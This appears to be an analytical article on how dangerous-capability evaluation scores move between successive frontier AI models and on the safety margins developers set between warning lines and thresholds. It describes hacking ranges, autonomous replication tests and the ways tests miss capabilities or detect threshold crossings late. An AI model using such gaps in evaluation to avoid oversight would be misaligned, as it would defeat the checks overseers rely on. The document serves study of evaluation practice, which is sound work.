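# How far dangerous-capability scores have moved between successive frontier AI models

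## What counts as a jump between two model versions

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. Developers of the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, run these tests around a release and publish the results in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington think tank, reserves the word "dangerous" for a capability that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so a high score alone does not make a model dangerous. Knowledge of virology, for example, matters if a lack of it was holding somebody back. The primer separates this question from misalignment, a model's failure to behave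 as its makers intended, because a model that does what it is told can still help someone cause harm.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Two government bodies also test models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI evaluates models before public release under agreements with developers, and has reported more than 40 evaluations, some of models that remained unreleased. Private testers tend to specialise. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. SecureBio works on biological risk, and Irregular, a security company, works on hacking.

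Two versions of one developer's model, in the same tier, are adjacent releases if the second directly replaced the first. The jump is the change in score between them on the same test, whatever its size. If jumps are small, developers can learn a good deal about the new model by testing the old one, and they can leave a safety margin between the score that triggers a warning and the capability they fear. If jumps are large, the new model may already have that capability before anyone tests it. It therefore matters how jumps are measured, and subtracting one percentage from another is a poor way to do it.

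### The three families of test

Hacking tests take two main forms. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model must recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. AISI grades its CTF tasks by the human skill required, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". But even the expert tasks isolate single skills, as AISI noted in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Testers therefore also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack in many linked steps. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to the takeover of a corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The range has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

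Biology tests range from written questions to experiments with people. AISI has private question sets on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique, and compares models' scores with those of people with doctorates. Good written answers are fairly weak evidence of danger, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. For this reason, uplift trials compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio described its work as moving in this direction, from "does the model know biology" to whether the model expands anyone's capacity for harm.

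Autonomy tests assess what a model can do by itself over hours or days, such as repairing software, training other models, or carrying out pieces of AI research. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. A time horizon has no natural maximum, whereas most scores in the other two families cannot exceed 100%.

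### Percentage points and odds

The size of a jump depends on how it is measured. In percentage points, a hypothetical jump from 10% to 20% of tasks solved is equal to one from 45% to 55% and twice as large as one from 90% to 95%. But going from 10% to 20% doubles a model's successes, and going from 90% to 95% halves its failures, while going from 45% to 55% does neither.

Odds account for both ends of the scale. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 20% means odds of 0.25 (one success for every four failures) and 95% means odds of 19. The odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old odds.

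CAISI measures models on a scale of this kind. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the probability that the model solves the task to be 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The odds of success are then e^(θ−δ), so a fixed gain in θ multiplies them by the same factor on every task. CAISI estimates θ and δ from results on many benchmarks at once and sets the units so that a 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten. The last column of the table converts the invented jumps to this scale, treating each score as the success rate on a single task.

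| Old score | New score | Points gained | Odds before | Odds after | Odds ratio | On CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 141 |
| 45% | 55% | 10 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 70 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 9 | 19 | 2.11 | 130 |

So the smallest of the three jumps in percentage points is nearly the largest in odds.

Odds ratios are flawed too, because one calculated from a headline score will usually understate the gain on individual tasks when those tasks vary in difficulty, at least if CAISI's model of the tasks is about right. Suppose a test has one easy task, which the model solves 90% of the time, and one hard task, which it solves 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. If the odds of success double on both tasks, the success rates rise to about 95% and 18%, and the average rises to 56%. The odds ratio calculated from the averages is then only 1.3, rather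 than 2.

The choice of scale can determine whether the gap between two models appears to close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that on any measure with a maximum, a model trained on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one trained on an exponentially growing budget, because both approach the same limit. On a measure without a maximum, the gap may persist or widen. The paper also derives, from an idealised account of how errors fall with training, that halving the error rate near the top of a benchmark takes roughly 90 times the training computation. If so, a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the error rate, could reflect an increase of that size.

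When a model scores 100%, its odds of success are infinite and the odds ratio can't measure the jump. The model is better than the test can measure, so the score gives only a lower bound. Solving all 100 tasks in a test, for example, is still consistent with a true success rate as low as 96%, or odds of 26 to 1. If the previous model's true rate was 90%, the odds rose by a factor of at least 2.9. Testers call such a test saturated, and saturation has become common in hacking evaluations. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturated within months.

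### Why long tasks magnify small gains

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. The whole attack then succeeds with probability p³², which rises from 3% to 52% as p rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

When the success rate on each step rises from 90% to 98%, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from about 3% to 52%. Eight points understate the gain per step, since the failure rate fell from 10% to 2% and the odds of success rose by a factor of 5.4, but the odds of completing the attack rose by a factor of about 31. Even a smaller improvement, from 96% to 98% per step, raises the chance of completing the attack from 27% to 52%. A model that is slightly more reliable at every step can therefore appear far more capable on a long task without having learned any new skill.

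*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reverses the calculation to find how many steps a model can complete. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, it can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with overall probability s. For a 50% chance of success, a model with p = 0.90 can complete about 7 steps, and a model with p = 0.98 can complete about 34.

The same researchers tested the assumption that steps are independent. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived, which needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the best of those that answered without writing out any reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per step declined as the task went on, partly because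 models make more mistakes when they can see their earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. An agent in a cyber range can also notice a failed step and retry it, which the formula does not allow for.

Real steps also vary in difficulty. If 31 steps are trivial for a model and it succeeds at the remaining one 5% of the time, it completes the attack 5% of the time, and only progress on that one step will help. A sudden success on a range may therefore come from slightly better reliability on every step or from one new skill, and the completion rate alone isn't enough to determine which. The difference matters for predicting the next model's results, because reliability tends to improve gradually, while the missing skill might appear at any time.

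### All-or-nothing scoring

The arithmetic of long tasks is also central to an older dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a safety test that finds none in one model would be little evidence that the next model will lack them.

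Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparently sudden gains in ability often come from the scoring. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then accuracy is roughly p to the power L. Accuracy therefore stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even if p improves evenly. When the researchers rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by counting the wrong tokens, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under two scoring rules, both of them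 all-or-nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, but the evidence does not show that it produced every jump on record. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two multiple-choice examinations rose sharply at a certain point in training, even under continuous measures. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds counterexamples from modular arithmetic and translation.

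Real attacks are also largely all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps but fails at the last does not get the database, and someone who completes all but one stage of making a pathogen does not get the pathogen. If the harm depends on finishing, a steep rise in the completion rate is a steep rise in danger and not just an artefact, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

Partial credit can show improvement before a model starts completing attacks. In the 32-step example, a model with a 0.80 chance of success at each step completes the attack less than once in a thousand attempts and gets through 4 steps on average. At 0.90, it completes 3% of attempts and averages nearly 9 steps. A tester who made ten attempts with each model would probably see no completed attack from either, but the average number of steps would have doubled. AISI reports both completed attacks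 and average steps for its ranges. The scoring of The Last Ones also tracks progress through nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Treating an intrusion as all-or-nothing is a simplification, since a half-finished intrusion can do damage and an attacker who fails may try again. With a 3% chance of success per attempt, twenty independent attempts have about a 46% chance of at least one success. On a monitored network, the early failures would presumably expose the attacker, but on AISI's range they have no consequences.

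### How much ten attempts can show

Long tests are expensive, so testers run them few times. Suppose a model completes a range in 3 attempts out of 10 and its successor in 6 out of 10. These results don't establish that the true success rate doubled, because 3 in 10 is consistent with any true rate from about 11% to 60%, and 6 in 10 with any from 31% to 83%. (These are 95% Wilson intervals, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such experiments.) If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would split the nine at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 attempts with each model.

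Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made the general case for reporting such uncertainty. But the usual formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed rate, is unreliable for small tests. For 0 successes in 10, it gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were certain. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0 to 28%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test results with 3 to 100 questions each and found that the usual intervals contained the true value less often than claimed at every test size. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson method or a simple Bayesian one.

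A score of zero is hard to interpret when assessing safety. A model that fails all ten attempts may still have a true success rate above 25%, so a successor that succeeds in three of ten is not necessarily better. More attempts reduce the uncertainty, but only about performance on the simulated network being tested.

### Changes that come from the test

A score can also change without any change in the model's capability. Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, probably has the largest effect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a hacking test on which GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% once other testers gave it better tools. A model that refuses a task usually scores the same as one that cannot do it, which is why CAISI had some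 system-level safeguards switched off for its capability tests. Scores can also rise because answers leaked into the training data or were accessible to the model during the test. Testers sometimes change the grader, human or automatic, between one model and the next. They also sometimes test a checkpoint saved before training ended, which may be weaker than the released model.

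## The safety margins that developers stated

Developers keep training a model between tests, so it can gain capability that nobody has measured. From 2023, several developers planned for this by setting a warning line, a test score below the capability threshold at which their policies require stronger safeguards. A model that has just crossed the warning line should still be below the threshold. The distance between the two is the safety margin, which developers also call a buffer.

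The early rules mostly used effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that K times the training computation would have produced. A developer that doubles its computation and finds a training method twice as efficient therefore raises effective compute fourfold. Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question and allowed for replacing the metric later.

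### The condition a margin must meet

The largest jump between two tests, plus measurement error, plus the capability that better elicitation would add, must not exceed the distance from the warning line to the threshold. In effective compute these quantities are factors, so they multiply:

J × E × L ≤ M

M is the margin, J is the largest growth between one test and the next, E is the factor by which the last test may have understated the model's capability, and L is the gain that better prompts, tools or fine-tuning could still bring out. J has to be the largest growth because a margin that covers only average growth fails whenever a model improves faster than usual.

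Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, combined tests at every 4x increase in effective compute with a 6x margin between the warning line and the threshold. If a model scores just below the warning line, its effective compute can quadruple before the next test, leaving it a factor of only 6/4 = 1.5 below the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, training between tests uses 77% of the margin. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover everything else, including measurement error and elicitation. If those two share it equally, each can account for at most a factor of 1.22.

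The same 1.5x margin also has to cover improvements made after the main training run. If those improvements accumulate steadily and the tests are otherwise perfect, the margin covers gains worth up to about 5x effective compute a year when tests are three months apart (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), and up to 2.25x a year when they are six months apart.

Testers observe scores rather than effective compute, so they also have to translate the margin into a gap between two scores, and that gap can be small. If halving the error rate near the top of a benchmark takes about 90 times the computation, as Fogelson and colleagues estimated, six times the computation removes only about a quarter of the errors. If the threshold were a score of 85%, a warning line set at one-sixth of the effective compute would be at about 80%. But a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly could have a true success rate from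 71% to 87% (a 95% Wilson interval), so one such result could not distinguish a model at the warning line from one at the threshold. On long tasks, the same gain in computation may produce a much wider gap in scores, but testers can usually run far fewer attempts.

### Anthropic's 6x margin and its removal

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to testing at every 4x increase in effective compute and every three months, and to setting its warning lines 6x below the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

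Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) describes how the company applied the rule. It tested models that had reached 4x the compute of the last one tested, including models still in training, and retested its most capable model every three months to account for better fine-tuning. Choosing J requires forecasting the gain in capability from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic hoped eventually to forecast this gain exactly, but could not yet do so. It also saw no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous capability and training the model to have it. If that is right, L has no natural upper limit, and a developer has to decide how much effort by an attacker its margin should cover.

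In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and said that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the 6x margin. Its techniques could not predict this confidently, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary. That judgement may well have been correct for the models of the time, but nobody had shown that the 6x margin existed in at least one domain.

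Version 2.0, published the same month, kept the 4x interval, extended the three months to six and no longer gave a figure for the margin. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. It defined this as "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods". It measured finetuning and elicitation in calendar time because it had no metric for them. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise. This rule stayed in force through versions 2.1 and 2.2.

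Anthropic replaced the 6x margin with a requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It included headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the months after testing, but noted that such effects were very hard to estimate. Its staff were to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next comprehensive round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This made the lack of a numerical margin less serious, since uncertainty about the margin was supposed to lead to stronger safeguards.

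Versions 2.0 to 2.2 also contained a warning line based on capability. In version 2.2, the threshold for autonomous AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would consider this ruled out if it could show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do those tasks, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold. It never quantified the distance between the warning line and the threshold, which would depend on how quickly models progress from tasks of a few hours to a whole job.

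Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments through developers' revisions of their safety policies and found that the 4x trigger had disappeared. Its nearest counterpart is a schedule of Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the risk from its models every three to six months. The company announced the new schedule but did not mention dropping the trigger. A fixed schedule alone bounds J only if the pace of progress is also bounded, because a developer that speeds up can make a larger jump in the same six months.

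Anthropic also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training if a model in training matched one that required its stricter security standard and that standard was not yet in place. In version 3.0, as Zhu documents, the corresponding promise to delay development applies when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate. A margin gives a developer time to prepare, but even a wide margin guarantees little if the developer may continue unprepared.

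Anthropic has since revised the thresholds too. It clarified the threshold for AI research in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and changed the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 (May 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the changelog of a companion document links it to another revision of the threshold for automated research. Moving a threshold changes the margin even if the warning line stays the same.

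### OpenAI, Google and Naver

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every 2x increase in effective compute, the shortest interval of any major developer. It did not specify a safety margin. A 3x margin would have exceeded the test interval by a factor of 1.5, as Anthropic's did. Version 2, of April 2025, has no compute interval and ties testing to new frontier models and other significant changes. It also provides that versions distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from a model below OpenAI's "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu found no mention of this provision in the twelve-item list of changes that OpenAI published with the new version. The provision assumes that the original model is far enough below the threshold that fine-tuning will not push it over, but does not specify how far that is. Zhu's collection, whose latest documents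 date from July 2026, contains no later version of the Preparedness Framework.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The early-warning tests were designed to leave an adequate buffer before a model reached what Google calls a critical capability level, but the company did not give the buffer's size. To cover the gap between tests, the buffer would have to be more than 6x in effective compute, and a 9x buffer would leave a factor of 1.5 to spare. Later versions drop the 6x figure and introduce warning lines called alert thresholds, which Google has since applied to its Gemini models. Google still has not stated the size of the buffer between an alert threshold and a critical capability level.

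Google DeepMind also made some of its critical capability levels vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it set one threshold for AI research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Seven months later it changed this to acceleration "from historical rates", though it announced that it had sharpened its definitions. Without the 2x figure, outsiders cannot easily work out how far below the threshold a model is.

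Naver, a South Korean internet company, had a rule much like Google's. From June 2024 it aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. The threshold was based on performance rather than computation, and Naver did not explain how it would recognise a sixfold increase without running an evaluation. Naver dropped the rule in July 2026 and said so in its press release.

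| Policy | Start | When to test again | Size of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | 4x effective compute, or three months | 6x effective compute |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | 4x effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | No figure |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months | No figure |
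| OpenAI, first version | December 2023 | 2x effective compute | No figure |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | New frontier models and significant changes | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | May 2024 | 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | A buffer of no stated size |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 to 3.1 | February 2025 | No fixed interval | Alert thresholds, with a buffer of no stated size |
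| Naver, first version | June 2024 | Three months, or a sixfold gain in performance | No figure |

Anthropic's 6x is the only margin in the table with a size, and it lasted 13 months.

These revisions fit a wider pattern. Zhu counted 306 changes to existing commitments in the policies of seven developers, and 75% of them weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Developers repeatedly removed numbers from their rules on triggers and thresholds. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentage is open to dispute. But anyone can compare the two texts and see that the 4x trigger is gone.

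### What the European Union asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, calls for developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty, including capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people circumvent. The first two correspond closely to J and L. The Code also calls for lighter tests at suitable trigger points, which developers may define by time, training compute or stage of development. It does not specify the interval between these tests or the size of the margin.

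The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories as of December 2025. Signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update, but they don't have to publish a number. xAI's framework of June 2026 replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a particular test with criteria "incorporating a margin of security". That phrase is compliant but commits the company to little, and Zhu found no published explanation of the change.

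### Relying on a margin or testing the model itself

A developer can avoid releasing a dangerous model in two ways. It can test the model itself before release, or it can test an older, similar model against a threshold low enough that, if the older model stays below it, the new one is very unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic's first policy relied on this kind of safety margin, and Google's did too, by its own account. OpenAI has mostly set out to test the model it is about to release.

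Testing the actual model removes J from the condition, because no training takes place between the test and the release. E and L remain, because the test may understate the model's capabilities and users may later find better ways to use it. The plan also requires a finished model, enough time to test it properly, and a company willing to postpone a launch if the results are bad. Commercial pressure makes all three harder to secure. OpenAI ran some of its 2024 tests of the reasoning model o1 on an early checkpoint, which scored below the already released o1-preview on some of them. Such results are weak evidence about the finished model unless the developer again includes a margin for the difference.

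Testing just before release also comes too late for some risks. A model can be dangerous while it is still in training or in use only inside the company, for instance if somebody steals it. A margin can cover that period, but only if the developer has a defensible estimate of the largest jump, tests on schedule, and can convert scores into distance from the threshold. The developer must also act on warnings when the model is probably still harmless. With a wide margin, it will often strengthen safeguards earlier than it had to, which gives it a reason to narrow the margin or leave it unquantified.

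Anthropic's versions 2.0 to 2.2 combined the two plans. A notably more capable model underwent its own comprehensive assessment, while a smaller update could be released based on an earlier model's results. Anthropic always compared a new model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed, so small updates could not add up to more than a 4x increase in effective compute without triggering a new assessment. If it had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, three successive 3x gains would have multiplied effective compute by 27 without a comprehensive assessment.

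### How long a crossed line can go unnoticed

The condition assumes that a test will catch a model that has crossed the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled tests that can miss the crossing. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and let the true level rise by one unit per time step. Testers take a model to be as dangerous as the most severe capability any test has demonstrated. The detection rate, k, measures how readily the tests reveal danger at a given level. If k is constant, the probability that testers have not noticed the crossing by the time danger reaches level y is e^(−k(y−5)).

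Tests with the lower of two detection rates missed the threshold crossing just under 10% of the time. When they detected it, they took an average of 1.5 steps. Quadrupling the detection rate cut the average delay to 0.5 steps. When the researchers assumed that testers had few good tests for danger above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose to about 40% at the lower rate and about 10% at the higher rate. When they moved the threshold up into this poorly tested range, tests at both rates missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

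The reported results match detection rates (k) of 2 for the stronger tests and 0.5 for the weaker ones. Applying the formula to a warning line instead of the threshold turns these rates into margins. For a 95% chance of noticing the crossing in time, the margin must be at least 3/k, which is 1.5 units for the stronger tests and 6 units, more than half the scale, for the weaker ones. A developer with poor tests therefore needs a much wider margin, even if it tests on schedule and its models improve steadily.

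Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and did not estimate detection rates from real evaluations. They also assumed that all danger lies on one scale and that tests never raise a false alarm. Their advice on where to focus testing still applies. If testers concentrate on capabilities close to those of current models, they have little means of detecting a sudden advance, but if they concentrate on the threshold, they may not see a model approaching it. They recommend dividing resources between the two, and warn that the longer developers wait to build good tests, the more they will have to spend in a short time.

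### How the frameworks score on test frequency

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%. The grades measure written commitments, not how often a company tests.

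Anthropic scored 100% on how often to test, as the only company to specify both a fixed period and a change in compute. Naver scored 90%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Seven also scored 10% or less on accounting for gains after training. Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest score on that measure, 50%, and Microsoft had committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months to account for such gains. Eight companies scored 10% or less on putting numbers on their thresholds. Many of these policies therefore lack a fixed interval and a measurable threshold, and without those nobody can check whether a margin is wide enough.

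Anthropic and Naver received the two highest scores for test frequency, partly for their performance-based triggers. Within about seven months of the grading, both had dropped those triggers. Anthropic kept a calendar interval, and Naver moved to assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards.

Making the frequency of tests depend on noticing a jump in capability is also risky, because developers learn about the pace of progress mainly from testing. Google's later framework partly takes this approach, providing for more frequent tests if the pace of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. If a model improves sharply just after one round, the evidence that would justify an earlier test may not appear until the next round, when the model could already be past the threshold. A rule based on training computation avoids some of this delay, because a developer knows how much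 computation it is using during the training run. Gains from better algorithms or fine-tuning are harder to see in advance, so a fixed date is probably the safer trigger for those.

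## Hacking and autonomy tests in 2023 and 2024

According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, or grew roughly eightfold in the fourteen months after OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. Scores from 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the tests from those years include some of the first independent comparisons of two successive model versions on the same tasks.

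When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described the model's hacking ability in words rather than with a score, so the difference between GPT-4 and later models can't be calculated. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the outside security experts OpenAI hired found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to read at once, but performed poorly at building working exploits. It was better at drafting phishing emails.

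OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reports the model's results on 172 CTF tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. With 172 tasks in all, 1% of the professional tasks can be only one or two tasks, so the difference between the collegiate and professional scores means very little. The tasks at both levels were too hard to measure modest progress.

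A security expert at OpenAI assigned the levels by judgement. All the collegiate and professional tasks, and most of the high-school ones, required at least two linked steps that a model could not copy from a textbook. A year later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) left out the high-school level, the only one on which GPT-4o had scored clearly above zero, because its tasks had become too easy to indicate risk.

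### Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024, and an upgraded version with the same name on October 22. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which later became CAISI) and UK AISI tested the upgrade before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two institutes had shared results for the first time, although each ran its own tests. They also tested the June version and GPT-4o for comparison, as well as o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on some tests.

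Both institutes put the models in a simple loop. The model proposed a command, software ran it and returned the output, and the model proposed another. The testers had tuned this setup mainly for the two Sonnets, so comparisons between the Sonnets are fairer than comparisons with OpenAI's models.

UK AISI used 47 hacking tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 developed privately, and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. On the 29 tasks at the "technical non-expert" level, the upgraded Sonnet solved 90%, the June version 82% and GPT-4o 52%. On the 14 tasks at the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice", they solved 36%, 29% and 0% respectively. The upgraded Sonnet's seven-point gain over the June version at apprentice level comes from solving five tasks instead of four, and five out of 14 is consistent with a true success rate from 16% to 61%.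 Every model failed three tasks rated "practitioner" or above.

Staff also helped the upgraded model with a few tasks it had failed. On one of the hardest, it consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not get past the third, even with hints. On an apprentice-level networking task, it made a correct plan once it understood the task but failed to carry it out. Such attempts count as zeros in the success rates.

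US AISI tested both versions on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of attempts and the June version in 25.3%. From the June version to the upgrade, the success rate rose from 70% to 100% on one task and fell from 70% to 40% on another.

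The autonomy results were mixed too. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, the success rate rose only from 64% to 66%. On its general reasoning tasks, which include finding information and interpreting data, it rose from 29% to 47%. About half of that gain came from one of the six groups of tasks, in which the model had to work out whether activities were profitable. US AISI asked the models to improve machine-learning programs, on a scale where 0% is the unimproved program and 100% is the best human result. The average score rose from 46% to 57%, which US AISI did not consider statistically significant.

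### Anthropic's early autonomy line

By May 2024, Anthropic was also running its own tests under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, checking its most advanced models for autonomy, hacking and weapons-related knowledge before deployment. It had published a report on Claude 3 Opus, and its internal stress-testing team warned that the tests might have missed some of that model's capabilities. Anthropic later wrote that its hacking evaluations began in February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench. Unless that date refers only to regular testing on public benchmarks, as it may, it conflicts with the earlier account. The institutes' results are therefore the more reliable record of hacking ability for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

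The autonomy tests checked for autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic's policy set a line on these tests, and people disagreed about what it required. A critic who surveyed developers' testing practices in 2024 read the policy as requiring stronger safeguards for any model above the line. On this reading, Anthropic had disregarded its own policy by implying that it might not strengthen safeguards if a model crossed the line. The critic accepted that the line might be too low, but argued that Anthropic should then raise it officially instead of treating it as only a warning.

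No model had crossed the line, so Anthropic had not broken the commitment even on the critic's reading. Another passage of the policy described the line as the way to implement the safety margin, which makes it a warning line. In October 2024 the critic withdrew the charge and conceded that the policy was ambiguous and had not really made the commitment.

Anthropic had acknowledged in May that parts of the policy were ambiguous. It said a poor result on its tests would be strong evidence that a model was not "at or near" a dangerous capability, which leaves open what a good result would prove. Anthropic had set test thresholds in advance partly to keep commercial pressure from eroding its standards, and accepted that they might be "somewhat crude or arbitrary".

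The critic was right to withdraw the charge, I think, but the ambiguity was a real defect.

A model just below the line had no margin left if the line was the danger threshold itself, but was still a factor of six in effective compute away from danger if the line was a warning. Outsiders could not tell from a score which kind of line it was.

### o1-preview, o1 and the unfinished checkpoint

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and replaced it with o1 on December 5. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of o1 before its release. On Cybench it solved 18 of the 40 tasks within ten attempts (45%), against 14 for o1-preview (35%) and 11 for GPT-4o (27.5%). It solved every task that any comparison model solved, plus four that o1-preview did not. If each of those four tasks had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would have favoured the same model one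 time in eight, so the evidence for a real gain is suggestive but not strong.

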